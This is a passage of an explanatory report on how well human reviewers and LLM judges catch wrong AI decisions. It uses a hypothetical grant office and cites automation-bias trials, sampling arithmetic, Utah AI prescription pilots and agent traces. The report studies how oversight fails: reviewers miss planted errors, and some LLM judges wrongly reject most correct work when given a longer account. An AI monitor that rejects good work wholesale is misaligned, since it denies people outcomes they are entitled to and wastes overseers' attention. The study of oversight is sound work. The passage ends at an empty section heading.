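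Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* recommends the tool for groups that include policy and legal staff, saying that a visual display helps people with different expertise share what they find. That may well be true, but the guide offers no evidence that the words LIT colours are the ones that decided the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested similar methods on models that classify images. Some highlighted much the same parts of a picture even after the researchers had replaced what the model had learned with random numbers, so the highlights can't have depended much on how the model made its decision.

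That study concerned images, and other methods passed its tests, so it doesn't show that LIT's highlights are wrong. A practical obstacle is that the calculation needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. Google's tutorial uses Gemma, which anyone can download.

Highlighting is most useful to a caseworker for suggesting which details may have influenced the decision. If the surname is highlighted, she can change it and run the application again to see whether the decision changes.

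## Do reviewers catch wrong decisions, and what helps them?

A caseworker who reviews 100 refusals has to change the wrong ones without changing the right ones. Researchers have studied how well people do this by giving them AI advice on a case, planting mistakes in some of it, and recording what they decide. The trials did not test inspection tools, and participants usually saw no trace or prompt versions. In most trials, no real person's health, job or rent depended on the decision. The results still matter to the grant office, because a caseworker who reads "refuse" before forming her own view is in much the same position as a doctor who reads ChatGPT's diagnosis before making one.

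### Reviewers often follow planted errors

Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to check their answers. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received sound recommendations on all six cases, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three. The group with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for the group with errors, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026). Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

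The averages appear to include the three cases where both groups had sound advice, so the loss on the other three was probably larger than 12 points. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, the trial included no untrained physicians, so we can't tell whether the training helped. But 20 hours of training didn't prevent automation bias.

Checking a finished text is closer to what a caseworker does. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and about the same share of planted omissions.

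Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who thought a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens at work, because no hospital would keep a product that was wrong so often.

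A system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, also in Sánchez's review, the readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A caseworker may likewise read a file less carefully if the model hasn't marked it "send to caseworker". In another experiment, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

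### Following a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers would correct racial bias. The researchers asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job. According to the University of Washington, where three of the four researchers work, each participant read a job description and five résumés, then picked three men to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose.

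The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control their bias. With no recommendations or neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI recommended candidates of only one race, participants followed it about 90% of the time. They also followed moderately biased recommendations, modelled on real systems, whichever group these favoured. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who thought they were poor or unimportant.

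The 90% figure measures agreement with the AI, not mistakes. Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, a participant could defend almost any choice among them, and following the AI seemed to have no downside. The bias became visible only when the researchers added up many choices, a problem discussed in the next section.

### Recognising an error and acting on it

The experts in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did better than the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages. The 12 experts, who all had teaching experience, scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw a language model's score and rationale for each criterion, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the model's scores with false ones at least two points away on a five-point scale. They told the experts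 to "verify, don't copy" but didn't mention the planted errors.

The experts disagreed with the model on 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But they revised their own ratings only 21% of the time after seeing a planted error and 17% of the time after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating.

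This may not be a failure, because the experts had already scored each video themselves, so the best response to a false AI score was often to leave their own alone. Only 17% of their revisions after a planted error moved towards the false score, which is roughly 11 revisions out of 312 ratings. They also seem to have learned from the model's genuine scores, since their average error on those items fell from 0.87 to 0.73 of a point. Some of that improvement may come from practice, as no group rated the videos a second time without AI for comparison.

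At the grant office, keeping the existing answer has the opposite effect. The caseworker has no earlier rating of her own, and the refusal stands unless someone changes it. If she notices an odd rationale, marks it "doubtful" and moves on, she has recognised the error, but the applicant still gets a refusal letter.

### When explanations help

A rationale that doesn't reveal why the model decided as it did could still help a reviewer find a mistake. The best recent evidence for this comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. The model was right on six and wrong on four. Each group of 20 saw a different kind of support:

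| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A recovery meant that a participant rejected the model's wrong answer and chose the correct one. Model-written explanations raised both agreement and recovery, as a good explanation should. Participants who read them were the only group to score higher than the model's own 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

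The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, where people had to work out the missing part of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation in words or as a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

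In a second puzzle experiment with 100 people, the recovery rate was lowest in the group given model-written explanations (16.2%) and highest in the group shown probabilities (37.5%). The differences between groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and two different models supplied the advice, so this is weak evidence that explanations made recovery worse.

The difference between the tasks probably comes from how easy the explanations were to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An LSAT question contains the whole argument in a short text, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with that text. She may have to solve most of a visual puzzle herself to check a description of its pattern.

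Grant rationales vary in how easily a caseworker can check them. A caseworker can check "Her March statement shows savings of €6,200" in seconds if the statement is open beside it. "The hardship was not sudden" sounds just as definite, but the caseworker has to read the whole file to judge it.

Other experiments give more reason for caution:

- In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's label, tutors followed wrong advice less often than members of the public. When they saw written reasoning, the two groups did about equally badly.
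- A trial with 457 clinicians, described in *From model failure to system harm*, found that a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that marked areas of the image gave no significant protection. That AI wasn't a language model.
- *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the style of a model's explanation changed how often people relied on it without changing how often they were right.

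Showing reviewers the evidence for a decision may help them more than explaining the decision. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased reliance on a language model's answers, while links to sources helped people reject wrong ones. Both explanations and links made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. To show the evidence, the grant office could put the relevant line of the bank statement next to each claim in the rationale.

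### Reviewers can make good decisions worse

Reviewers can reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. Rejecting good advice matters more when the model is more accurate.

One trial made many researchers take the problem seriously. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians each worked through up to six difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 alongside their ordinary resources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet access to it barely improved the physicians' scores. But the researchers had carefully refined the prompt for the model-only test, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and eight of the 50 had never used a language model. The trial took place in late 2023, so it's a poor guide to what physicians do with current models.

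Later results are better. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and pointed out disagreements. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the model's opinion first, and 82% when they gave their own first. The model alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly higher than the clinicians who used it. The tool helped the clinicians, but there was no sign that they improved on the model. Another trial, summarised by NEJM Clinician, randomly assigned 92 physicians to make decisions about tests and treatment with or without GPT-4. Those who had it did significantly better.

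The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which also covers AI systems that aren't language models. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, on average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

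People can improve on a strong model if they know when to trust it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly. The people alone got just over a third right, and the best AI on each team got about three quarters. Participants succeeded mostly by choosing well between two AI answers, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both. A caseworker who knows about signed statements for cash workers can add knowledge the model lacks, but she may do more harm than good if she has only a general feeling that the model is too strict.

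Reviewers can also have personal reasons to overrule a model. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. Some still replaced its answers with their own, which were right only about 25% of the time, because they were concerned about how they would look. A caseworker may similarly worry that her manager will think she is unnecessary if she never changes a decision.

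### Fifty errors before review and 49 after

Suppose the grant office's model makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. Caseworkers review all of them and correct 20 of the 50, but they also wrongly overturn 19 of the 950 correct decisions (2%). That leaves 30 old errors and 19 new ones, so the 1,000 reviews reduce the total number of errors only from 50 to 49.

The general formula is:

errors after review = W × (1 − c) + (N − W) × f

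N is the number of decisions, W is the number that were wrong before review, c is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and f is the share of right decisions that they overturn. If c stays at 40% and f at 2%, the benefit depends on how good the model already was:

| Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in 1,000 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
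| 50 in 1,000 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

The same caseworkers remove almost a third of the errors when the model is poor, but more than double the number of errors when it is very good. If an office upgrades its model several times without changing its review procedure, its caseworkers could therefore go from removing errors to adding them without the office noticing, especially if it counts only the errors they correct.

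A reviewer's doubt shouldn't automatically reverse a decision. If caseworkers reviewed 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and questioned them at the rates from *EduPanel* (44% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones), they would flag 22 errors and 95 correct decisions. Reversing all 117 would increase the number of errors from 50 to 123. If a second caseworker read those files carefully instead, the office could correct most of the 22 errors and leave most of the 95 correct decisions alone.

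Some errors are also more serious than others. If the 20 corrections all saved people from wrongful refusal and the 19 new mistakes all paid people slightly outside the rules, the review was worth having even though it reduced the total number of errors by only one. Reviewing only the refusals makes this kind of result more likely, because a caseworker can't create a wrongful refusal, though she may still leave one in place.

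### Accuracy ratings and warnings from other models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who ran the 44-physician trial, later tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave six cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 physicians trained in AI. The recommendations for three cases again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

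This trial provides some of the most relevant evidence for the grant office because it tested a language model's advice, included wrong advice, and measured the quality of people's decisions. But the true gain could be small. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the light for each case produced the gain.

The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and other models may detect these more easily than errors they would also make. If all three models treat payslips as required for a cash worker, the cleaner's refusal will get a green light. The office should check such ratings against its own model's past mistakes before relying on them.

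A warning needs to point to a particular case. A general reminder at the bottom of the screen is easier to add, but *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a randomised trial with its result in the title, "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail".

### Judging before seeing the output

Another remedy is to hide the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. In single decisions, such steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog*. But people tend to dislike them, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the versions that worked best were often the most frustrating.

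The trial by Everett and colleagues compared clinicians who judged a case before seeing a language model's opinion with clinicians who saw the opinion first, and found no clear advantage in judging first. The three-point gap in overall scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. But the researchers hadn't planted any errors, so the trial mostly measured how well clinicians used good advice. After the clinicians who judged first saw the model's opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

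In the trial, the model was supposed to analyse each case independently, but the clinicians pasted in their own answers along with the case. Judging by the transcripts, those answers seem to have influenced the model's analysis. If the grant office wants two independent judgments, it would need to withhold the caseworker's label from the model.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this procedure using over 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, including skin cancer images, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. The procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

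When people's own view was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they adopted the advice only 34% of the time, so automation bias wasn't the main reason. Independent second judges chose the right answer in 71% of such disagreements.

If everyone's errors are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is:

accuracy = p × m + p × (1 − m) × p + (1 − p) × m × p

Here p is the accuracy of each person and m is the accuracy of the model. The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the model are both right, where only the first person is right and the second reaches the same decision, and where only the model is right and the second person reaches the same decision as the model. If caseworkers are right 90% of the time and the model 95%, the combined accuracy is 98.1%. Out of 1,000 decisions, 19 would be wrong instead of the model's 50, and a second caseworker would have to read about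 140 files.

Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so real errors aren't independent. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People who received wrong advice directly kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, Berger's procedure did 11.9 points worse than ordinary AI advice. It still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

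That result is awkward for human oversight, whose main purpose is to catch the AI's mistakes. The first caseworker also has to decide every case from scratch, so the office would save little of her time. The procedure makes more sense for a sample of decisions or for the refusals alone. The AI systems the paper describes in detail were mostly older kinds that sort images or predict outcomes, so the office would need to test the procedure on its own language model.

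### Planting errors in the review queue

The grant office can measure its own reviewers the way these trials did. It could take 30 old applications with agreed correct answers, change the model's label and rationale to wrong ones, and mix these cases into the queue with some correct decisions. The share of planted errors that caseworkers catch gives c in the formula above, and the share of correct decisions they overturn gives f.

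The office should plant the kinds of mistake its model really makes, and check that a careful reader could find them in the file. It must plant them in copies of files, so that no applicant receives a false refusal. Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of their 34 planted errors, because the experts' consensus was unclear or because finding the error required knowledge from outside the video. Thirty errors give only a rough estimate of the share that caseworkers catch. If they catch 12, or 40%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

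*EduPanel* planted errors to measure how well reviewers caught them, but neither it nor the other language-model trials here tested whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites indirect support for the idea, a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Reviewers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them, and the ten correct suggestions the radiologists saw at the start probably had a similar effect. Planted errors would give caseworkers something to find even when the model is good, provided they learn the results afterwards.

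### A bias test first, and more time

Some of the 528 people in the résumé study first took an implicit-association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal automatic associations, in this case between race and status. According to the University of Washington's article, bias dropped by 13% among those who did. The paper by Wilson and colleagues describes the effect more narrowly, as an increase of up to 13% in the likelihood of choosing candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status. The study used simulated recommendations that imitated those of language models.

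The test is quick and cheap, so an office could try it before reviewers start on a queue. But it addresses only one kind of error, and it won't help a caseworker notice that the model has misread a bank statement. The result also doesn't show how long the effect lasts when someone reviews files every day.

The evidence is mixed on whether more time helps reviewers catch wrong decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists relied more on AI advice under time pressure. A measure of how far they moved towards the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites one experiment in which extra time helped people move away from wrong AI predictions, but also a finding that people with more time were more likely to give up their first decision and accept the AI's. None of these studies tested decisions by a language model.

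People may also spend extra time persuading themselves that the AI is right. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer when more depended on their answers, yet they tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. The grant office should give its caseworkers enough time to open the bank statements, since nobody can check a file in 30 seconds. It should also tell them how to use that time, such as by writing down their own label first or finding the document behind each claim in the rationale.

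## What stays hidden when decisions are read one at a time?

Even if the grant office's caseworkers have plenty of time and judge every file they open correctly, they can miss a rare error, because it may not turn up in the files they read. They can also miss unequal treatment of a group, which may not show in any single file.

### Errors too rare for the sample

Say the office refuses 10,000 of its 40,000 applicants a year, and 1 refusal in 200 is wrongful. That makes 50 people. A caseworker reads 100 refusals picked at random. Each has a 99.5% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 100 are correct is:

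0.995^100 = 0.61

About six times out of ten, the reviewer finds no wrongful refusals. She would have to read about 600 refusals to have a 95% chance of finding a wrongful one.

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for working out what a clean sample proves. If a reviewer finds no errors in n cases, how high could the true error rate p still be? The usual answer is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

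(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the office checks 100 refusals and finds none wrongful, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all refusals are wrongful, but that could still mean up to 300 a year. To lower the bound to 1 in 200, it would have to check 600 and find none wrongful. The rule works only for a random sample with no errors. A single error among the 100 raises the bound to nearly 5%.

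*AI Evals*, from hamel.dev, recommends reading at least 100 varied traces and stopping once further traces reveal no new kinds of failure. This is a sensible way to find a product's common faults, but most random samples of 100 would contain no example of a fault that affects 1 case in 200. Software also picks many of these traces for variety or because they look like known failures, so the share of bad traces among them can't be used to estimate the share in live use.

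### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The AI works from face scans and a questionnaire, so its decisions look quite different from the grant office's, but the sampling arithmetic is the same. It can choose only from approved treatment plans, and it doesn't prescribe pills or treat severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The state's agreement with the company relaxes some state rules for the pilot and states that this is not an endorsement (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

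*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) reports that physicians review the prescriptions in three stages. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's description of them. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. ABC News reports that the sample is 10% of prescriptions each month, but ASCO AI in Oncology reports weekly reviews.

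If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three puts the error rate below 3%, and if they find none in 500, below 0.6%. If they notice only half the errors, which is plausible given the trials in the previous section, these bounds double to 6% and 1.2%.

These bounds are calculated from the size of each stage and don't come from Nolla Health or the state. They assume that later patients resemble earlier ones. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13. Five hundred clean cases among adults would be weak evidence about these younger patients.

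According to ABC News, each new stage of the pilot requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The pilot could therefore meet the agreement requirement even if physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions. Two dermatologists may disagree about an acne cream without either being wrong, but five in 100 is compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. An absence of serious adverse events in the first stage would reflect the work of both the AI and the two physicians, who can stop a bad prescription. From the second stage on, patients get the AI's choice directly, so the number of prescriptions the physicians changed or blocked in the first stage is more useful than the absence of adverse events.

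Once the checks shrink to a sample, evidence builds up slowly. If the service issued 300 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would cover 30 of them. Matching the evidence from 500 cases would take almost 17 months of clean samples, which is longer than the pilot lasts.

Another Utah pilot requires more review. Legion, a company whose AI handles prescription renewals, must have a physician check each of the first 250 requests before it goes to the pharmacy, and the physician and the AI must agree on over 98% of them. Physicians then review the next 1,000 after they go to the pharmacy, with over 99% agreement required, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. If physicians found no errors in those 1,000, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3%.

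The bound needs to be lower when errors do more harm. An error rate just under 0.6% may be fine for a mild acne cream when patients can message a physician. At the grant office, the same rate could mean nearly 60 wrongful refusals a year, some of them to people about to lose their homes.

### A gap that no single file shows

Suppose the office counts its decisions by group and finds that it approved 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 540 of 1,000 in group B. If both groups had the same underlying approval rate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

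A caseworker could read all 460 refusals in group B and find a sensible reason for each, such as a missing bank statement or an undated letter from a landlord. If the model is stricter with group B, the evidence may be in group A's approvals, where an applicant with the same undated letter got the money. She won't see that file if she reads only refusals. She wouldn't notice the gap from experience either. If she had read 100 files from each group, a gap of 60 approvals to 54 or larger would appear by chance about two times in five, even if the model treated both groups alike. The bias in the résumé experiment described earlier was hidden in the same way.

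But the tally doesn't show that the model treats the groups differently. The whole gap could come from missing paperwork:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| All documents present | 525 of 750 (70%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |
| A document missing | 75 of 250 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| **All applicants** | **600 of 1,000 (60%)** | **540 of 1,000 (54%)** |

Among applicants with the same paperwork, the approval rates are identical. Group B does worse because more of its members are missing a document.

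That would rule out one problem with the model, but the office should still ask why group B has more missing documents. If many of its members work for cash, the document rule is excluding them, and a perfectly consistent model would apply that rule to thousands of them. Equal approval rates could also hide harsher treatment of group B if its applications were stronger on average.

A gap between groups is therefore a reason to investigate. The office can split the tally by the facts that should affect the decision, read approved and refused files side by side, and use matched reruns on many cases to test whether the group itself changes decisions. It needs to know who belongs to which group, but many offices don't record this and traces seldom contain it.

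The same kind of count can reveal other problems. If the share of refusals jumps on the day version 12 of the prompt goes live, somebody should look at version 12, even if each refusal seems reasonable. A product manager can chart this share by day in a spreadsheet.

### How a case reaches a reviewer

How the office picks files also affects what reviewers find. With a random sample, nobody has to guess beforehand what the errors look like. Random sampling is also the only simple way to estimate how common errors are. But, as noted above, reviewers spend most of their reading on correct decisions and miss rare errors.

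Complaints take little effort to collect and usually point to something that matters to somebody. But people tend to complain only if they know how, have the time, and suspect a mistake. The cleaner has three weeks to find her rent, and her letter gives a sensible-sounding reason, so she may spend that time borrowing money instead of appealing. Hardly anyone complains about a grant they shouldn't have received.

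The office can also use the model's confidence to select files for review, sending a caseworker those with low confidence. The dangerous errors are then the ones made with high confidence, because this method doesn't flag them. The cleaner's refusal was one of these errors, and a caseworker saw it only because it was in a 5% random sample.

In another Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI decides whether to renew a prescription or refer the patient to a physician. According to early results in ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%. Physicians thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate. Their agreement with the renewals was 91%, and rose to 97% after a second physician's review.

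For 1,000 requests, that works out as 280 referrals, about 193 of them appropriate, and 720 renewals. Physicians still disagreed with about 22 of the renewals after the second look. If they read only the referrals, they would never see those 22. The company knows about them because physicians are still checking renewals. The figures are rough. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

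The remedy is to keep reading some of the cases the model didn't flag, as the insurance-approval team described earlier does with its high-confidence cases. Suppose the grant office's system flags 1,000 of the 10,000 refusals, and caseworkers read all of those and a random 300 of the other 9,000. If all 300 are correct, then probably fewer than 1% of the unflagged refusals, or at most about 90 people, are wrongful. The office should count errors in the two groups separately, because flagged cases contain more errors and combining them with the random ones would make the model look worse than it is.

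### Letting another model choose the files

An LLM judge can read every decision, which no caseworker could, and pass on the suspicious ones. How many errors would it miss?

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,285 exchanges between 112 patients and a Mayo Clinic AI assistant that answers questions before and after surgery. Two physicians classified each exchange separately and then settled their disagreements. The LLM judge received the question, the answer, details of the operation and approved medical guidance. The researchers had refined its prompt on 132 invented questions and didn't change it afterwards.

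The judge and the physicians put 93.1% of the exchanges in the same one of four categories, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.852, which is high. For choosing files, a simpler table is more useful:

| | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Physicians: incorrect** | 322 | 35 |
| **Physicians: correct** | 50 | 878 |

If the physicians had read only the 372 flagged answers, they would have saved 71% of their reading and found 90% of the bad answers. But they would have missed 35 wrong or badly handled answers to patients' questions that the judge had approved. The 93.1% figure counts a slightly incomplete answer and a failure to send someone to emergency care as the same kind of mistake, so the clinic would want to know how serious those 35 were. The judge had extra reference material, but it ran on the same model as the assistant, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may well fail to recognize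 some of the assistant's mistakes.

In this study, 28% of the answers were bad, but at the grant office only 50 of 10,000 refusals are wrongful. A judge that performed equally well there would flag 45 of the 50, along with about 540 correct refusals, so caseworkers would find one real error in every 13 flagged files. Reading 580 refusals at random would turn up only about three errors. But after a week of false alarms, caseworkers may start to uphold flagged refusals without reading them carefully. The other five wrongful refusals would be among the more than 9,400 unflagged files, which nobody opens.

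The office also can't assume that its judge is as good as the clinic's. hamel.dev suggests having an expert label 100 to 200 examples of each kind of failure and saving 40% to 45% of them for one final test, which should include 30 to 50 bad examples if possible. This is hard when errors are rare. If 1 in 200 refusals is wrongful, a caseworker would have to read about 8,000 random refusals to find 40 wrongful ones. The office would probably have to plant errors instead, which may be easier for a judge to catch than real ones. Even if the judge caught 36 of 40 errors, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%.

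### Judges that reject good work

A judge can also fail by flagging too much. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models judged another assistant's work when it came with a longer or shorter account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. The paper calls this account a procedural trace, but it is prose written to look like careful checking, not a stored record of the run.

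Each of the 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The assistant recommended a restaurant that met either all of them or all but one. The judge saw customer reviews, always including the one that exposed the mistake. The researchers varied the assistant's account, from none to a detailed one in which the assistant claimed to have double-checked the requirement the restaurant failed to meet. This produced 4,551 usable judgments.

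The judges caught 99.3% of the errors with no account and 100% with the most elaborate one, so an impressive account did not persuade them to accept bad work. But some of them rejected more good work as the account grew more detailed. In the most susceptible model, the share of correct recommendations wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. A grant office that used such a judge would get nearly every file back flagged, which would not help it choose what to read.

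Part of the problem was that some reviews weren't labeled with the restaurant they were about. The models gave the missing labels as the reason for about 60% of the false alarms in that condition. Adding labels cut the false alarms sharply, although the susceptible models still rejected more good work when the account was longer. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, barely changed.

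The evidence of each error was always on the page, so the study doesn't show how well judges perform when evidence is missing or buried in a long file. It does suggest some simple precautions. The office can label every extract with the person and document it came from, so that a judge doesn't mistake the brother's bank statement for the applicant's. It can test the judge with and without the model's rationale. It can also include correct refusals in the test alongside wrongful ones, because a judge that catches every planted error may just be rejecting almost everything.

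### Runs too long to read

So far, a caseworker could read any one decision in full. That may change if the office replaces its single model request with an agent. Suppose the agent looks up tax records, emails the landlord, asks the applicant for missing papers and checks everything against the grant rules. If it takes 200 steps and each adds 500 words to the trace, the trace will be 100,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, a caseworker would need nearly seven hours to read the trace for one application.

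Errors are also more likely in long runs. If each of the 200 steps has a 1-in-200 chance of going wrong, independently of the rest, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Many such errors are harmless, and the agent may correct others later. But suppose that at step 14 it opens the tax record of someone else with the same name. Every later step can be careful and consistent, and a caseworker who reads only the last few pages will see a well-argued refusal. If she reads 20 steps at random, she has a 10% chance of reading step 14.

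*AI Evals* advises beginners to note the first failure they see in a trace, because early mistakes cause later ones. That helps a reviewer describe a bad run, but she has to find the failure first. Software can do some of the searching, such as checking in every run that the tax number matches the applicant's, which takes no judgment and no reading. hamel.dev gives the example of checking that an agent cancelling a customer's order picked the right one and told the customer only after the cancellation went through. The caseworker can then concentrate on the steps where the agent opened a record, sent a message or settled a disputed fact.

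A language model could also summarise the run for her. She would be relying on the model to flag the wrong tax record, and summaries leave things out, as the Home Office found with its asylum interviews. A summary is safer if each claim links to the step it came from, though links can't help her with a step the summary omits.

For high-stakes decisions, the office might do better to give caseworkers less to read. The agent could collect the documents, and the model could then make the decision in a single, separate request, using only those documents. A caseworker could read that request and the response in full, alongside the originals. She would still need a way to find out what the agent had failed to collect.

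## What happened when US officials used prompts to select grants and contracts for cancellation?

In 2025, US officials used language models to help choose which grants and contracts to cancel at two federal agencies, and the prompts and many of the outputs later became public. The two people running the models worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created that January to cut spending. One kept the outputs in a spreadsheet, and the other ran a script on his laptop. They had no dedicated inspection tool, but anyone who could open those files could read the prompts and outputs in plain English.

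### Grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities

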